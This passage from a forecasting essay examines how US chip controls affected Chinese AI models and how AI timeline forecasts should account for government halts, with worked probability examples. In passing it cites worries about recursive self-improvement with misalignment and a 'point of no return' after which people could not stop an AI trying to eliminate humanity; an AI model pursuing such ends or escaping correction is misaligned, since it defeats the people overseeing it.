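A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end the rentals. It requires data centres outside the United States to have a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That limit is equal to about 750 H100s and applies to the combined total across linked data centres.

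At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates it took to train Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The limit is therefore low enough to hinder the training of a flagship model. If the limit works, we may see many rental contracts for slightly fewer chips than it allows, at data centres that do not share workloads.

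If China's computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, losing the quarter of it that is rented would set the country back by nearly four months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would make the setback nearly eight months. Companies that rely on rented chips would be set back far more than this average, and those with large stockpiles less.

#### Did scarcity make Chinese models more efficient?

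Chinese models have improved a lot with small training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, a year later, took about 45% more compute and scored roughly 9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute had followed the trend of fourfold growth per year, it would have increased by 300%. Alibaba may have trained a larger model in 2025, at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure is speculative.

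The runs grew little while capability kept rising, which is close to what we would expect from the table for developers with limited compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also came close to a leading American model. It scored 145 in November 2025, 2 points below xAI's Grok 4 from July, and its estimated training compute was less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

American companies have trained efficient models too, so the controls may not be what led Chinese companies to find better methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140 in August 2025 after about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, slightly more than xAI's Grok 3, which took about 70 times as much compute. OpenAI had no comparable shortage of chips. Both comparisons also involve xAI models that used unusually large amounts of compute for their scores.

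An unknown part of the gains comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and so avoids some of the cost of working out how to produce them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns. Anthropic blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, also called Zhipu. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's design.

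The shortage has been more visible when companies run their models than when they train them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how users complained in 2025 that Kimi K2 was very slow, and how DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Benchmarks that measure only the quality of answers would not show this effect.

#### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

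If the controls had stopped Chinese development in October 2022, the lag would have grown by a month every month and would now be about four years, but the measured lag is far shorter.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 8 index points |
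| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware) | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The second row is not directly comparable with the others, because some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not Chinese, and some Chinese models are closed. Its two figures, 8 index points and four months, also show how uncertain it is to convert points into months. At the 14 index points a year that Epoch AI measured at the frontier, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. The lag in months depends on when a closed model first reached a given score, and new models arrive in uneven steps.

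Other measures make the gap look smaller or larger. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models in Stanford's AI Index, but a percentage on a test cannot be converted directly into time. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in July 2026 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on that index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of this change came from new American models and part from a revision of the index.

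Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies keep making distillation harder. The Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the lag could last for quite some time, citing the cost of large training clusters.

#### What can the lag tell us about a halt?

The short lag shows that these controls did not halt Chinese AI development. They may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how large the lag would have been without them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had not learned from American work, which suggests that imitation offset much of their disadvantage, whatever its cause.

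It is also weak evidence of how well a worldwide ban on training would work. The controls allowed every training run that a Chinese company had the chips for, and they left the leading American companies free to produce models worth imitating. If both countries stopped training, followers would soon run out of better models to learn from. A better-enforced ban could therefore slow them more than the chip controls did, but it could also fail in other ways, such as through secret training.

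Chinese companies' own plans count against the idea that extra compute no longer brings much. Sceptics of scaling could infer this from the short lag, since Chinese companies come so close with a small fraction of the compute. But according to the sources quoted by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Tencent has told analysts that the training of its Hunyuan models will slow. If the two companies gained nothing from more compute, they would not expect to suffer much from losing it, though both may also need chips to serve customers and to test ideas.

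We cannot yet blame the recent delays on the November rule. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, and one source said better defences against distillation had already helped delay it. The rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size, so the company continues to improve its models by other means.

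The rule affects some companies more than others, which may make its effect easier to isolate in 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects limits on distillation to delay minor updates first, because these depend on later stages of training. He expects limits on compute to delay the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

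Data centres that already rent out more than the permitted amount must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Moonshot and the companies that use Huawei chips all face the same defences against distillation. If Moonshot's flagship slips much further than theirs after that date, the rule will be the most likely cause. If all the flagships slip by about the same amount, the loss of models to imitate will be a better explanation.

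## How should a forecast combine the two?

A forecaster should first estimate how fast AI would advance if no government stopped it, then how likely a halt is at each speed of progress, and then use both estimates to work out an overall chance. Few published forecasts show these steps. Some leave halts out and others include them without giving a separate figure, so their dates often aren't directly comparable.

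### What do published dates assume?

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. One of the project's methods needs only three estimates. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that AI made engineers at AI companies about twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus 1) would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about spring 2028.

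Nothing in this calculation represents a law or a treaty. The project's full model adds other factors, such as growth in compute, but all its forecasts now hold only if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The project admits that it used to be unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks the chance is 50%, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project had not yet settled whether its forecasts should allow for non-technical delays, so that date may not be comparable with later ones.

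The dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) depend on a different condition, that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In April and May 2026, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave this a median probability of 80%. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

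The experts' median of 2050 therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees. If we include it, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall median would be around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

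The institute's condition does not rule out a halt. An expert who expects one should give a later year or a chance below 80%, but readers cannot tell how much of either answer is due to politics. A percentage in such a survey may not be a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises how people interpreted questions about what the panel itself would say. If everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will say AGI exists, the expected share is 30%, but the chance that a majority will say so is close to zero.

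Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting website, asks when someone will announce a single system that passes several tests. One test is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. In August 2025, the median date from 1,741 forecasters was July 2032, and by July 2026 it had moved only to October 2032. Forecasters are predicting what will actually happen, so they should allow for a halt. A copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, shows 2036. But that figure is an average of possible dates, and a few very late dates raise an average much more than a median.

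In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He says in a footnote that he assumes no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) instead includes restraint as one step in its forecast. It multiplies ten probability estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The five steps about technology and production multiply to about 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), AI-caused delay (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%), and they reduce the total to 0.4%. Leaving out only regulation would raise it to 0.6%. The forecast is therefore low mostly because of the technology and production steps,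 although it falls below 1% only when the possible derailments are included.

| Source | What AI has to do | Forecast | Treatment of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replace a company's software engineers | About spring 2028 by the simple method | Assumes none |
| Metaculus | Pass a set of tests, publicly | Median of July 2032 | Included |
| Astral Codex Ten | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median of 2034 | Assumes no international pause |
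| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform top professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Included |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 | A separate step |

The 22-year gap between the first date and the institute's doesn't measure a disagreement about the speed of technical progress, because the dates are for different milestones and rest on different conditions. A ban on release alone could also affect the two milestones differently, because an Automated Coder could exist inside one company, while the institute's AGI has to be commercially available.

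### Is there a good forecast of a government halt?

No published forecast gives a reliable probability of a government halt. The closest questions are on Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes one of them. Two of the Manifold figures come from *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027* and from a market listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*.

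| Event | Chance | Date of figure | Forecasters | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | 5% | June 2026 | About 110 (Metaculus) | Countries can sign a treaty without enforcing it |
| An international pause on large training runs is in effect on 1 January 2028 | 5% | February 2025 | Unknown (Manifold) | Old |
| The US and China belong to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 16% | August 2025 | About 22 (Metaculus) | Monitoring alone would count |
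| The US restricts computing capacity before 2050 | 40% | Unknown | About 106 (Metaculus) | Covers one country, over a long period |
| Any country bans advanced AI before 2027 | 20% | May 2026 | 5 (Manifold) | A ban on use in a country without frontier developers would count |

The two 5% figures come closest to the definition of a halt. But every dated figure in the table is older than the July attack on Hugging Face and the shift in opinion that followed.

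Forecasts about restraint can go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Solflare's market *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gave a 13% chance that a leading developer would pause any research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. OpenAI's pause in August seems to fit that wording. This does not prove the market wrong, since events with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight.

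Other forecasts cover government intervention short of a halt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Even the June order against Claude Fable 5 did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the model.

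*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government will build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. In such a project, the government would decide when training starts and stops, but it would be competing to develop AI rather than halting development.

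Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate humanity. In his most likely scenario that point comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, so his 40% is compatible with a 5% chance of a treaty before 2030. The 40% is also one person's judgement, and the pause he has in mind could allow training to continue at a slow, agreed rate.

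### How do the causes affect each other?

Fast progress makes a halt more likely in any given year, because it frightens people and makes serious accidents possible. Fortune (2026) reported in July that researchers at the leading developers were worried about recursive self-improvement combined with misalignment. If models had stopped improving, there would have been much less reason to worry about recursive self-improvement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise expect the odds of regulation to "rise massively" once people see AGI coming.

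The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expect more danger from faster progress. They put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid, and at 1% if it is slow. A much smaller disaster could be enough to cause a halt. The experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, they see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by that year.

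A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute imagined a scenario in which terrorists use a powerful language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty against training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP. The scenario depends on AI being good enough to do the damage. It also assumes China is at least five years behind, which makes agreement easier than it would be with the real lag of several months.

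A plateau weakens the case for a halt, since legislators have less to fear from the next model, but it also gives them more time. Alexander thinks longer timelines make a pause more likely, which can be true even if a plateau makes a halt less likely in any given year. Suppose the chance of a halt is 10% a year in a fast world that reaches the milestone in 5 years, and 5% a year in a slow world that takes 15. The chance of a halt before the milestone is then 41% in the fast world and 54% in the slow one. By a fixed date, such as the end of the fifth year, a halt is more likely in the fast world, at 41% against 23%.

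Forecasters can count restrictions on inputs twice, because such restrictions can look like a resource ceiling. If a freeze on data centres slows the growth of compute, a forecaster who extrapolates the slower trend has already allowed for the freeze and should not deduct more for "regulation". A forecast that assumes no restraint should use the compute developers could have obtained without the freeze, while an overall forecast should use the amount they will probably get.

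### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster considers two worlds equally likely. In the fast world, AI reaches some milestone by a given date unless governments halt development. In the slow world, it misses the date even without a halt. Using invented numbers, say the chance of a halt is 40% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one, and any halt comes in time to prevent the milestone.

| | Halt | No halt | Total |
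|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 20% | 30%, milestone reached | 50% |
| Slow world | 2.5% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Total | 22.5% | 77.5% | 100% |

The forecaster can now give three different answers:

- If nobody intervenes, the chance of reaching the milestone is 50%, the chance of a fast world.
- Given that no halt is observed, it is 30 out of 77.5, or 39%.
- Overall, it is 30%.

The second figure is lower than the first because the absence of a halt is evidence of slow progress. Most cases that end in a halt are fast ones, so slow ones make up a larger share of the rest. If we learned only that a halt had occurred, the chance that progress was fast would rise from 50% to 89%.

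A tempting shortcut is to multiply the 50% chance without intervention by the 77.5% chance of no halt. This gives 39%, which is too high for the overall figure. By coincidence it almost equals the second answer above, which makes the mistake harder to notice. The multiplication would be right if a halt were equally likely in both worlds. Here the forecaster has to use the chance of no halt in the fast world:

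overall chance = chance of a fast world × chance of no halt in a fast world = 50% × 60% = 30%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn against the same mistake when they ask whether their steps use probabilities that are truly conditional on the earlier ones.

The error changes direction if halts are more likely in the slow world. If the chance of a halt were 5% in the fast world and 40% in the slow one, the overall chance of AI arriving by the date would be 47.5%, above the shortcut's 39%. Governments would then mostly be stopping AI that was going to miss the date anyway. Alexander makes a similar point about his own numbers. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 20% and the chance of a pause at 40%, but he doesn't multiply them to lower the risk to 12%, partly because he thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that were safer to begin with, and partly because a pause may only postpone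 the danger.

#### Late and temporary halts

A halt may come too late to stop a milestone. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that a new American law would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule. He notes that even after a financial scandal or crisis, major laws took 8 to 15 months to pass, and agencies often need another 12 to 24 months to write detailed rules. Another reader replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 2001 attacks and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. If only half the halts in the fast world came in time, the overall chance in the example would rise from 30% to 40%. A forecaster should therefore give a halt less weight for a milestone expected in 2028 than for one expected in 2040.

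The length of the halt also matters. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if development goes as fast as it can. If there were also a 40% chance of a permanent halt before that milestone, regardless of how fast progress is, his figures would fall to 36% and 48%, and the chance would not reach 50% until after January 2035.

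If the halt lasted two years and progress then resumed at the old rate, the chance by January 2035 would be about 77%. This assumes that Halstead's probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2035. A permanent halt therefore lowers the chance by 32 percentage points, while a two-year halt lowers it by about 3, although both are equally likely.

### Which condition does a forecast use?

"If nobody intervenes" and "given that no halt occurred" sound alike, but in the example the probability is 50% for one and 39% for the other. The AI Futures Project's condition is closest to "if nobody intervenes", because it assumes that nobody slows development, even in scenarios where somebody otherwise would.

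Metaculus has used the second kind in pairs of conditional questions. In one pair, 12 forecasters estimated that AI would become able to develop AI software in April 2027 if the United States did not restrict computing capacity before 2026, and in July 2028 if it did. No restriction came, so Metaculus annulled the second forecast and will not score it.

The 15 months between those dates are a poor estimate of how much a restriction would delay AI. A restriction that early would probably have meant AI was advancing alarmingly fast, which would bring the date forward and hide part of the delay. The forecasters also had little reason to think hard about a restriction they did not expect. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) gave such a restriction a 1% chance.

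The choice of condition also affects how accurate a forecaster appears. In 1,000 forecasts like the one in the worked example, a halt would prevent us from testing 225, and AI would reach the milestone in 300 of the remaining 775, or 39%. A forecaster who correctly gave 50% "if nobody intervenes" would look overconfident to anyone who checked only the cases without a halt.

### How should we score forecasts after a halt?

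Suppose Ana predicts that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 if governments allow it, and Ben predicts that a technical wall will prevent it. In 2028 the United States and China ban larger training runs, and 2030 passes without the milestone. Both forecasts should be void unless other evidence shows what larger runs would have achieved, because Ana's condition was not met and the wall Ben predicted was never tested.

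The same rule applies to a forecast that governments will halt AI. Suppose Clara predicts a government halt by 2030, but models stop improving in 2028 because extra compute no longer helps, and no ban follows. Clara is wrong, even though progress stopped by the date she gave. If legislators had instead passed a ban in 2029, she would have been right about the ban, but that would not show that the ban held AI back.

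Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses mean that development is no longer going quite as fast as is technically feasible. Taken literally, the AI Futures Project's condition has already failed, so no outcome could count against its dates. Forecasters can avoid this by saying in advance how much restraint would void a forecast, such as a binding ban on larger training runs that lasts at least six months. They can adjust for shorter delays, so that a six-week pause might explain why a forecast was six weeks too early, but not why it was two years too early.

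A forecaster should publish both the chance of a halt by the date and the chance of reaching the milestone if no halt occurs, so that we can score the forecast. We can always score the first, but we can score the second only if there is no halt. We can score the overall chance of reaching the milestone whether or not a halt occurs, so it is the best single figure for comparing forecasters who disagree about politics.

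### Should forecasts leave policy out?

Forecasts that leave out policy may omit the factor that matters most. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complains that its AI 2027 scenario underestimates regulation, along with limits on energy and chip production. The project's current condition excludes a ban but not chip and energy shortages, because shortages restrict what is technically feasible. If a halt were likely, the project's dates could be accurate about the technology and still mislead someone planning a career or an investment.

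The project considers its conditional forecasts more informative than guessing how much governments will slow development. It also uses its model to estimate how policies that reduce compute would affect progress. Legislators deciding whether to act need to know what would happen if they didn't, which they can't learn from an overall forecast. Investors do need the overall forecast, so forecasters should publish both kinds.

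Publishing an overall forecast can even make it wrong. If legislators in the worked example read that the chance of reaching the milestone was only 30% and dropped their plans for a halt, the chance would rise to 50%.
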